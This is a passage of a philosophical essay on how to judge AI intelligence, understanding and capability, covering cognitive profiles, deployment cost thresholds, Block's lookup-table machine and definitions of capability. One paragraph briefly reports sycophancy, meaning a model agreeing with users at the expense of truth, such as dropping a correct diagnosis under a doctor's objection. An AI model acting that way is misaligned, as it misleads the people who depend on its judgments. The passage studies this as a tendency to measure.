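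So the fourth premise should apply only to verdicts that change with reasonable choices. If a future system outperformed the people in a stated group at every ability under the same conditions, every way of weighting the abilities would give the same result, and a plain yes would be justified for that group.

### Intelligence as a cluster

A deeper objection is that intelligence may be one thing in the way that a biological species is. Members of a species share many features, none of them essential, and these occur together because of common causes such as shared ancestry and reproduction. Philosophers call such a group a homeostatic property cluster, where "homeostatic" means that some mechanism keeps the features together. The boundaries are fuzzy, as hybrids show, but the category is real and lets us predict unseen features from seen ones.

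Reynolds applies this idea to AGI. In a person, reasoning, memory and perception support one another, and when one is under strain, others can compensate. General intelligence would then be the set of abilities plus the mechanisms that hold them together. To find out whether an AI system has both, testers would measure its profile of abilities, disturb the conditions (for example, by imposing a delay or removing an external memory store) and measure the profile again.

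One of Reynolds's proposed measures takes the correlation *r* between the two profiles and converts it to a scale from 0 to 1:

stability = (1 + *r*) / 2.

This measure can miss a large drop in performance. Suppose a system's scores in three abilities fall from 80, 60 and 40 to 40, 30 and 20. Its performance has halved, but the two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, so its stability is 1. Testers would also have to report the size of the drop. Reynolds's second measure, which checks whether a system still knows newly taught material in later sessions, doesn't have this problem.

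If experiments showed that the abilities of AI systems support one another as people's do, the word "intelligent" would carry much more information about them, and there would be reason to doubt the second premise. Nobody has shown this yet. Even if the account is right, it doesn't support a yes-or-no verdict, because Reynolds holds that systems can belong to the cluster to different degrees.

### People have gaps too

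We readily call people intelligent despite severe weaknesses. Chen and colleagues mention Stephen Hawking, who could barely move. Henry Molaison is a closer parallel to a language model. After a surgeon removed parts of his brain in 1953 to treat epilepsy, he could form almost no lasting memories of new events. Two years later he scored 112 on an IQ test. If Molaison was intelligent, a zero for storing memories can't disqualify a model. *A bad definition of AGI* similarly argues that even if some general intelligences would get full marks on every ability, it doesn't follow that all of them must.

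This is a good objection to answering "no" because of a single weakness, but a weaker objection to dropping the yes-or-no question. Molaison could hold a conversation and solve puzzles, yet he needed other people to look after him for the rest of his life. He was intelligent, but that would have been a bad basis for deciding whether he could live alone.

We also learn more from the word "intelligent" when it describes a person than when it describes a model. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* explains that employers usually assume all adult applicants share basic abilities, so they test only the skills on which applicants differ. If we are told that a woman is intelligent but has a poor memory, we can infer most of her other abilities, such as recognising a cup and counting the people in a room. We have to test an AI system for each of these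 abilities separately.

### Never conceding

Someone who doesn't want to admit that AI is intelligent can keep asking for a more detailed profile until a weakness turns up. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses AI's critics of moving the goalposts in this way. Its example is Gary Marcus, who helped write the definition behind the AGI score. Marcus complained that Huang's announcement came with "no evidence and no definitions", but then pointed to ten tasks from a bet instead of that definition.

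A very detailed profile of abilities can be unfair, because with enough detail almost anyone will show a serious weakness. Suppose a critic rejects any system that falls below the 5th percentile of adults in any ability. If abilities were unrelated, this rule would reject 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40% of adults on a profile of ten abilities, and 99.4% on a profile of a hundred. Human abilities are correlated, so the true figures would be lower, but they would still rise as abilities were added.

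Writing down the cut-off in advance prevents this. Marcus and Miles Brundage did so when they said that success on eight of their ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality. A critic may still think the tasks are too hard or the wrong ones, but will know what result would count. Profiles can also make it easier to concede a point, because a sceptic can accept that a system reasons better than most adults without accepting that it is generally intelligent.

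Disagreement about whether AGI has arrived is poor evidence either way, because people who use different definitions can keep disagreeing about a system long after it has met several of those definitions. Huxiu, however, treats the disagreement as evidence that AGI hasn't arrived, arguing that it would have ended if AI had really crossed the threshold.

### Decisions need a threshold

The objection with the most practical force is that a ten-part profile alone can't settle the yes-or-no questions that arise in contracts, law and management, such as whether a payment is due or whether a company should use a system. The answer is to set a threshold for the specific purpose.

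OpenAI and Microsoft have replaced a contract clause that depended on the arrival of AGI with a fixed term, according to Huxiu. Brockman told reporters that AGI was now more of a concept for OpenAI's mission. Højer and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI had earlier tied a definition of AGI to profits. A court can check a date or a profit figure without a theory of intelligence. Laws often use similar cutoffs, such as a voting age of 18, even though people don't suddenly acquire judgment at that age.

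A threshold for using a model can be less arbitrary than a birthday, because it can follow from the costs of error. Suppose a company pays a clerk $2 per invoice to enter the amount into its accounts. The clerk gets 1% of invoices wrong, and an error costs $60 to put right. A model does the same job for $0.10 per invoice. If *e* is an error rate, *c* the cost of handling one document and L the cost of an error, the model is cheaper overall when

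c(model) + e(model) × L < c(clerk) + e(clerk) × L,

which rearranges to

e(model) < e(clerk) + (c(clerk) − c(model)) / L.

For invoices, the limit is 0.01 + 1.90 / 60 = 4.2%. Suppose the same company also enters bank transfers, where an error costs $600 and the other figures are the same. The limit for transfers is then 0.01 + 1.90 / 600 = 1.3%. As errors become more expensive, the savings on wages matter less and the model has to be nearly as accurate as the clerk.

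Suppose the model gets 3% of documents wrong in both jobs. In the last row of the table, a clerk checks each of the model's entries for $0.50 and catches 80% of its errors.

| Average cost per document | Invoices | Bank transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk alone | $2.60 | $8.00 |
| Model alone | $1.90 | $18.10 |
| Model with a clerk checking | $0.96 | $4.20 |

If the only choice is between the model and the clerk, the company should let the model work alone on invoices but not on bank transfers. These answers don't contradict each other, because each concerns a different use of the model, and neither implies anything about whether the model is intelligent. The third row shows that a yes-or-no choice between the two can leave out a better option, which is to have the clerk check the model's work. Checking depends on the clerk staying alert, and for bank transfers it stops being worthwhile if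 the clerk catches fewer than about 59% of the errors.

The company also needs enough data to tell whether the model's error rate is within the limit. If the model made 6 errors in a trial of 200 invoices, its measured error rate would be 3%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5%, which is over the limit. With 30 errors in 1,000 invoices, the measured rate would still be 3%, but the plausible maximum would drop to about 3.9%.

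A cognitive profile helps earlier, when the company is choosing which uses to try. In the 2026 workplace study, 410 employees in six occupational fields rated how important each of 18 abilities was for their work, and the researchers matched these ratings with the profiles of six AI systems. The scores rank possible uses by how promising they are. They don't show whether a system is good enough for any of them, because the employees rated how much each ability matters, not how much of it the work requires. The researchers compare the method to an aptitude test that shortlists job applicants, who must still pass a probationary period.

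Who sets the threshold also matters. Aguilera Briones argues that when a criterion's author profits from a particular result, the criterion is less fit to be a public standard, though not necessarily false. In the invoice example, the company pays for the errors, so it has a reason to set the threshold honestly. A seller of the model, or of the chips it runs on, would not have that reason.

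## What the system "is": claims about its nature

A company can decide whether to let a model enter invoices without knowing how the model works. Someone who calls the same model a parrot or a mind is making a claim about what it is rather than how well it performs. Four such claims are common: that a language model only predicts text, that it understands, that it is a mind, and that it is a mere tool. Test scores are relevant to all four, but they settle much less than people on either side often assume.

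### "It only predicts text"

In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots" ("stochastic" means random). They argued that a model strings words together according to how words combined in its training text, without any reference to meaning. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) explain in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* that such sceptics think predicting words teaches a model the form of language but not what it is about. In their example, a model can use the word "tickle" correctly, but it has never had the sensation through which people understand the word.

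"It predicts text" is a fair description of how a model's training begins, though developers then train it further, for example to follow instructions. It doesn't follow that the model cannot reason, because a training objective does not establish a limit on ability. Natural selection rewards only reproduction, yet it produced people who can prove theorems. The prediction objective rewards correct predictions, whatever process produces them. After "23 + 34 =", the best prediction is 57, and a network could produce it by remembering the sum or by adding. Remembering would work for two-digit numbers, which form only 8,100 pairs. But there are 810 billion pairs of six-digit numbers, and a network that has to predict those sums would do much better to learn addition.

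Two experiments show that the same training objective can lead to different results. Researchers trained one network only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello and could recover the state of the board from its internal activity. Another network, trained on taxi routes, predicted routes well, but the map implied by its predictions contained impossible streets. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) cites the first as evidence that a network had learned how its subject works and the second as evidence against it.

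The parrot claim would gain support if a model's success disappeared whenever the questions departed from its training text. It loses support when a model solves a problem nobody had solved, as OpenAI's did with Navier–Stokes. A defender could accept this and still maintain that the model's words have no connection to the things they describe, which better scores can't refute. Some philosophers reply that the people who wrote the training text provide the connection. We can refer to Napoleon without having met him because we belong to a community of speakers that goes back to people who did. Critics answer that a speaker also needs senses or an intention to communicate.

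### "It understands"

Agüera y Arcas wrote that systems like LaMDA, an early Google chatbot, "in a very real sense understand a wide range of concepts". Others argue that a word's meaning depends largely on its relations to other concepts, and that a model can learn these relations from text. Mitchell and Krakauer report a 2022 survey of 480 language researchers in which 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 49% disagreed.

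Supporters often cite test results, which don't show that a model understands as experts do, even when it outscores them, because a score measures only its answers and not how it reached them. An early model called BERT came close to human scores on a test of reasoning about arguments, but its score fell to the level of guessing when researchers removed giveaway words such as "not". Even a model that uses no shortcuts might reach its answers differently from an expert.

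Chen, Grimm and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls. LOOK-UP stores measured distances for certain times. EQUATION calculates the distance as d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. On one test LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. Someone who equates understanding with test scores would have to say that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better.

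If LOOK-UP has entries only for whole seconds, it can't answer a question about 2.5 seconds, while EQUATION gives ½ × 9.8 × 2.5² = 30.6 metres. Someone who looks inside the programs would also prefer EQUATION, because it represents how distance depends on time.

These are two different accounts of understanding. Chen, Grimm and colleagues describe two further requirements that people sometimes add to either one. The table applies all four to the question of whether a system understands anxiety.

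| What understanding requires | Evidence that would count |
|---|---|
| The right internal structure | Internal activity that corresponds to the main features of anxiety |
| The right abilities | Good performance, including on new cases |
| The right history | Training or interactions that connect the system to real anxiety |
| The right experience | Reason to think that the system feels something |

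As with "intelligent", people can agree on all the evidence and still reach different verdicts because they apply different requirements, so they should state their requirements first. Good performance on new cases is direct evidence of understanding under the second account, but only indirect evidence under the first.

### Block's machine

Maudlin's table of replies closely resembles a much older thought experiment. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, set out to refute the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. His imaginary machine works like this:

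1. A typed conversation lasts at most an hour. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite.
2. A large team of programmers lists every conversation in which the second speaker's replies all make sense. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might imagine how Block's Aunt Bertha would answer.
3. A judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.
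4. The judge types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues in this way until the hour is up.

The machine has a sensible reply to anything the judge types, but it only searches a list, so Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it prints a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man seems to play brilliantly, but the grandmasters devised the moves.

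Block would accept Martians as intelligent even if their psychology were very different from ours, so he isn't requiring intelligent systems to work like people. He claims only that at least one way of producing good replies, searching a list that someone else prepared, involves no intelligence. If he is right, performance alone can't show whether a system is intelligent.

#### The impossible size of the table

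The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine, and Block himself gives the calculation. Suppose there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. There would then be (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, whereas the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ particles.

Block answers that he is attacking a definition, and a definition fails if a counterexample is even logically possible. He also describes a smaller version, in which the programmers write one reply to each remark and arrange the conversations as a branching tree. The number of branches then depends only on the judge's 50 sentences, but with 10¹⁵ possibilities for each sentence, there are still (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ branches.

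Other defenders of the definition could add the condition that an intelligent system must reply sensibly without a search that grows exponentially. Block points out that this condition concerns the system's inner workings, so anyone who adds it has accepted his conclusion.

Block's answer works against a definition, but size matters when the question is about an actual model. A model with a trillion parameters can store only a negligible fraction of 10⁷⁵⁰ branches, so if it replies sensibly in conversations that nobody has had before, it must use a more compact procedure. That procedure needn't be understanding. Block imagines a hybrid that combines a few stored conversations with tricks like those of ELIZA, which spotted a word such as "father" and printed a stock question about it. The realistic dispute about language models is over how general their procedures are.

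#### New questions and inner workings

Researchers can investigate this with new questions, as with LOOK-UP. If the questions really are new, they would show when a system is using any lookup table small enough to exist. Block's ideal machine would still pass, because its list already contains every possible question, so identifying it would require evidence about its inner workings.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply with a similar title, disputes this last point, arguing that the machine's use of language, rather than its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. One possible sign is that a machine with a finished list can't discuss today's news. Block considered this and answered that an intelligent castaway who had heard nothing for 25 years couldn't either.

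Block also thinks that a computer wouldn't be intelligent if it calculated the movement of every particle in someone's body to predict what that person would type. This verdict is much less convincing than his verdict on the list. No programmer wrote the computer's replies in advance, so we can't explain its performance as an echo of someone else's intelligence. The case against the list therefore doesn't automatically extend to other unfamiliar mechanisms, including language models.

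### Understanding in degrees

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that understanding comes in degrees. His *Comment to Clatterbuck* (2018) calls comprehension "both partial and variable, even in our own species". Big Think quotes his example of a small child who "sorta understands" her own sentence "Daddy is a doctor". She knows who Daddy is and perhaps that doctors help sick people, but probably not what a medical degree is. Dennett saw no principled line above which "true comprehension" begins.

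In an interview with Big Think, Dennett also said that comprehension is an effect of many competences, which reverses the common view that people become competent because they understand. Children use words well before they know what words are, and they gradually adjust their use to match other people's. In *'A Perfect and Beautiful Machine'*, a 2012 essay for The Atlantic, he credited both Darwin and Turing with the insight that competence can exist without comprehension.

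In one of his examples, which lies between the two, a rat that has been ill after eating something can learn from that one experience to avoid the smell. This is better than repeated trial and error, but the rat is easy to trick because it relies on the smell without understanding what made it ill. Dennett describes the mechanism as a simpler substitute for a model with more comprehension.

Dennett's view doesn't imply that language models understand much. He recommended assuming that animals lack human-level comprehension until there is evidence for it. His view is also compatible with Block's verdict on the list-searching machine, since a scale of understanding can include zero. The two views differ most over cases in the middle, where Dennett expects no sharp boundary.

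A scale also needs a definition of what it measures. Chen, Grimm and colleagues explain that if understanding is internal structure, Newton's laws give a deeper understanding of the planets than Kepler's, because Kepler's follow from them. If it is ability, deeper understanding means answering a wider range of questions correctly. If it requires experience, someone who has eaten strawberries understands them better than someone who has only read about them. By this last measure, a model could rank below a toddler who has eaten strawberries, even if it ranks above a strawberry farmer by another.

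Mitchell and Krakauer consider three possibilities. Talk of understanding in language models could be a category error, like asking what colour a number is. Models could form concepts similar to ours. The large number of statistical patterns they store could also serve the same function as concepts, and perhaps amount to a new form of understanding. Mitchell and Krakauer argue that AI has probably created new modes of understanding, each suited to different problems, and that researchers need methods for studying them. Their remarks about what models lacked concern 2022 systems such as GPT-3 and PaLM, and are out of date as a description of what models can do.

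*Understanding Understanding* (2024) points out that they offer no definition of understanding. Without one, "a new form of understanding" could describe almost any result, good or bad. Dennett's view has a similar weakness if the description stops at "sorta understands". The description becomes informative when someone adds which questions about doctors the child can and can't answer.

### "It is a mind" or "it is a mere tool"

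Some researchers go beyond claims about understanding to claims about consciousness. Agüera y Arcas wrote in 2022 that neural networks were making strides towards consciousness, and others consider conscious AI inevitable. "Mind" can refer to thought or to conscious experience, and the evidence for each is different. Successful reasoning about new problems is evidence of thought, but it doesn't show that the system feels anything.

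Fluent talk about feelings is weak evidence that a model has them, because its training text is full of people describing theirs. People also readily attribute feelings to programs. Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary wanted him to leave the room so that she could talk privately to ELIZA, the chatbot he had created. A 2024 study by Colombatto and Fleming found that people who used language models more were more inclined to attribute experience to them. Better evidence would be that a model has the internal organisation that a well-supported theory of consciousness requires. If a model's reports of its feelings changed completely with the wording of the question, that would be a good reason to disregard them.

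The opposite claim is that a model is just a tool. Mitchell and Krakauer cite a scholar who argues that "intelligence" and "agency" are the wrong categories, because language models are compressed stores of human knowledge, more like libraries than intelligent agents. This view explains well why models contain so much information about so many subjects, but it explains less well how they can produce new proofs.

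"Tool" also describes what people use something for, which doesn't determine its nature. A guide dog does a job for its owner and still has a mind. Adding "mere" implies that nothing about the system itself needs studying, which we can test. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin list several tendencies that researchers could measure, including sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user at the expense of the truth. A hospital has good reason to check whether a model abandons a correct diagnosis when a doctor objects, but no need to check a textbook for this. Stable tendencies that neither the user nor the developer chose count against "mere tool", whereas behaviour that followed entirely from the instructions would support it.

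Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin describe two opposite errors: inferring a human-like inner life from fluent behaviour, which they call "mind projection", and dismissing any psychological organisation because the system isn't biological, which they call "mind blindness". They propose measuring a system's tendencies without first deciding whether it is conscious. This is sensible for questions about trust, but a profile of tendencies can't show that the question of consciousness has no answer.

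### From "is" to "can, when"

People often want to know from these claims what a system can do. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) defines a model as able to do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". The conditions include the prompt, the harness and the method of choosing tokens. A model "tries" when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task, which doesn't imply a conscious intention.

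The word "reliably" in the definition excludes luck. A program that prints random tokens will occasionally print a correct proof, but it can't do mathematics. The phrase "under some set of background conditions" allows for the difference between performance and competence.

The word "tries" excludes answers that are correct by coincidence. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to everything, then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but the model isn't adding. A tester can check for this by changing something that affects the sum and something that doesn't. Changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, but rewording "what is 23 + 34" as "what is the sum of 23 and 34" should not. The model told to answer 57 fails the first check because it still answers 57.

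A tester applies the definition by running many questions under several sets of conditions, discarding the outputs that aren't attempts at the task, and calculating the success rate for the rest. Suppose a model gets 500 sums. It attempts 400 of them and answers 392 correctly, but on the other 100 it discusses the history of arithmetic instead of adding. It succeeds on 98% of its attempts, which suggests that it can add, but a user under the same conditions would get a correct answer only about 78% of the time.

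A tester could use the definition to excuse failures by deciding afterwards that every wrong answer was "not really an attempt". Harding and Sharadin therefore require testers to choose the check for attempts in advance. They also warn against drawing conclusions when few outputs pass it. If only 10 of the 500 outputs were attempts, 10 correct answers would be little evidence that the model can add in general.

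To say that a model does something "reliably", we still have to specify how often it must succeed. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines a reliable capability as a probability of success above a chosen threshold, using a fixed amount of computation. Below a second threshold, close to zero, the model effectively can't do the task. If the upper threshold is 90%, a task that the model solves 70% of the time falls between the two, and neither "it can" nor "it can't" describes the result well. The right threshold depends on the task. Harding and Sharadin note that for hate speech, a single success may be enough to cause concern.

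With this definition, people can replace many claims about what a system is with claims about what it can do and under what conditions. "It understands contracts" might become "it finds a missing clause in 95% of contracts it hasn't seen, when given the full text". For DeepSeek-R1, "it cannot reason" might become "without tools, it makes about one mistake in 150 moves on the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi". Readers could check either statement, and those who disagreed could name the conditions under which it is false.

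The replacement is incomplete because, as Harding and Sharadin acknowledge, tests of behaviour can't distinguish two capabilities that would produce the same behaviour in every situation. Their example is a real grasp of meaning versus mere sensitivity to which words occur together. This is Block's problem again, and any solution would require examining the inside of the model.

### Profiles of awareness

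Researchers who study animal consciousness have already moved away from a single verdict. In 2020 Jonathan Birch and two colleagues proposed describing it along five dimensions: richness of perception, richness of positive and negative feeling, unity, experience of time, and sense of self. A crow and an octopus could then have different profiles without either being "more conscious" overall.

Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026), in *Just aware enough*, propose something similar for artificial systems. They set consciousness aside and define awareness as the ability to process, store and use information for goal-directed action. Their five provisional dimensions are awareness of space, of time, of the system's own physical state, of its own processing, and of the actions open to it. A swarm of delivery robots might do well on awareness of space and poorly on awareness of its own processing, while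 a program that classifies medical images might do the opposite.

Meertens and colleagues use Harding and Sharadin's definition to decide what counts as an ability. A tester would choose a dimension, identify the abilities that belong to it, and design tasks to suit each system.

More awareness doesn't always make a system more efficient. In one study, robots that moved boxes had either rough or exact information about where the boxes were, and could either only detect their own faults or also diagnose them. The combination with the most information was not the most efficient. A designer who asked only whether the robots were aware would have had no reason to try the other combinations.

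The proposal is still a sketch, with hypothetical profiles and no fixed tasks or measures. It also keeps a boundary between aware and unaware systems, since a thermostat that responds to temperature but can't adapt doesn't count as aware. Neuroscientists often use "awareness" for the contents of consciousness, so a high score could easily lead readers to conclude that a system is conscious, which Meertens and colleagues want to avoid.

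### Where a yes or no is the right answer

Some yes-or-no claims about AI systems are sound. GPT-2 is a Transformer and ConceptNet 4 is not. Anyone with access to the code can check this, and the answer doesn't depend on the reference group or test conditions. Facts about how a system operates can also show what it can't do. A model that accepts only text can't examine a photograph, and if a model's parameters don't change and nothing saves its conversations, it can't recall yesterday's. The argument "It predicts words, therefore it cannot reason" lacks this basis because it starts from how developers trained the system.

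Consciousness may be another exception. Some philosophers hold that a being either has experience or has none. John Searle compared consciousness to an on-off switch, although he allowed that its intensity can vary once it is on. Birch's five dimensions are compatible with this view, since they could describe how experience varies among the animals that have it. Researchers can therefore score awareness by degrees even if having experience is all-or-nothing.

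Performance data can't settle whether a language model is conscious, because a higher score would be equally compatible with two theories of what consciousness requires. Block has suggested that consciousness may need a biological basis beneath the level of computation. Meertens and colleagues report that he calls this "the meat condition". If he is right, a computer could match people on every test and feel nothing. If consciousness depends only on the right kind of computation, a computer could have it, but researchers would have to look for that computation inside the system.
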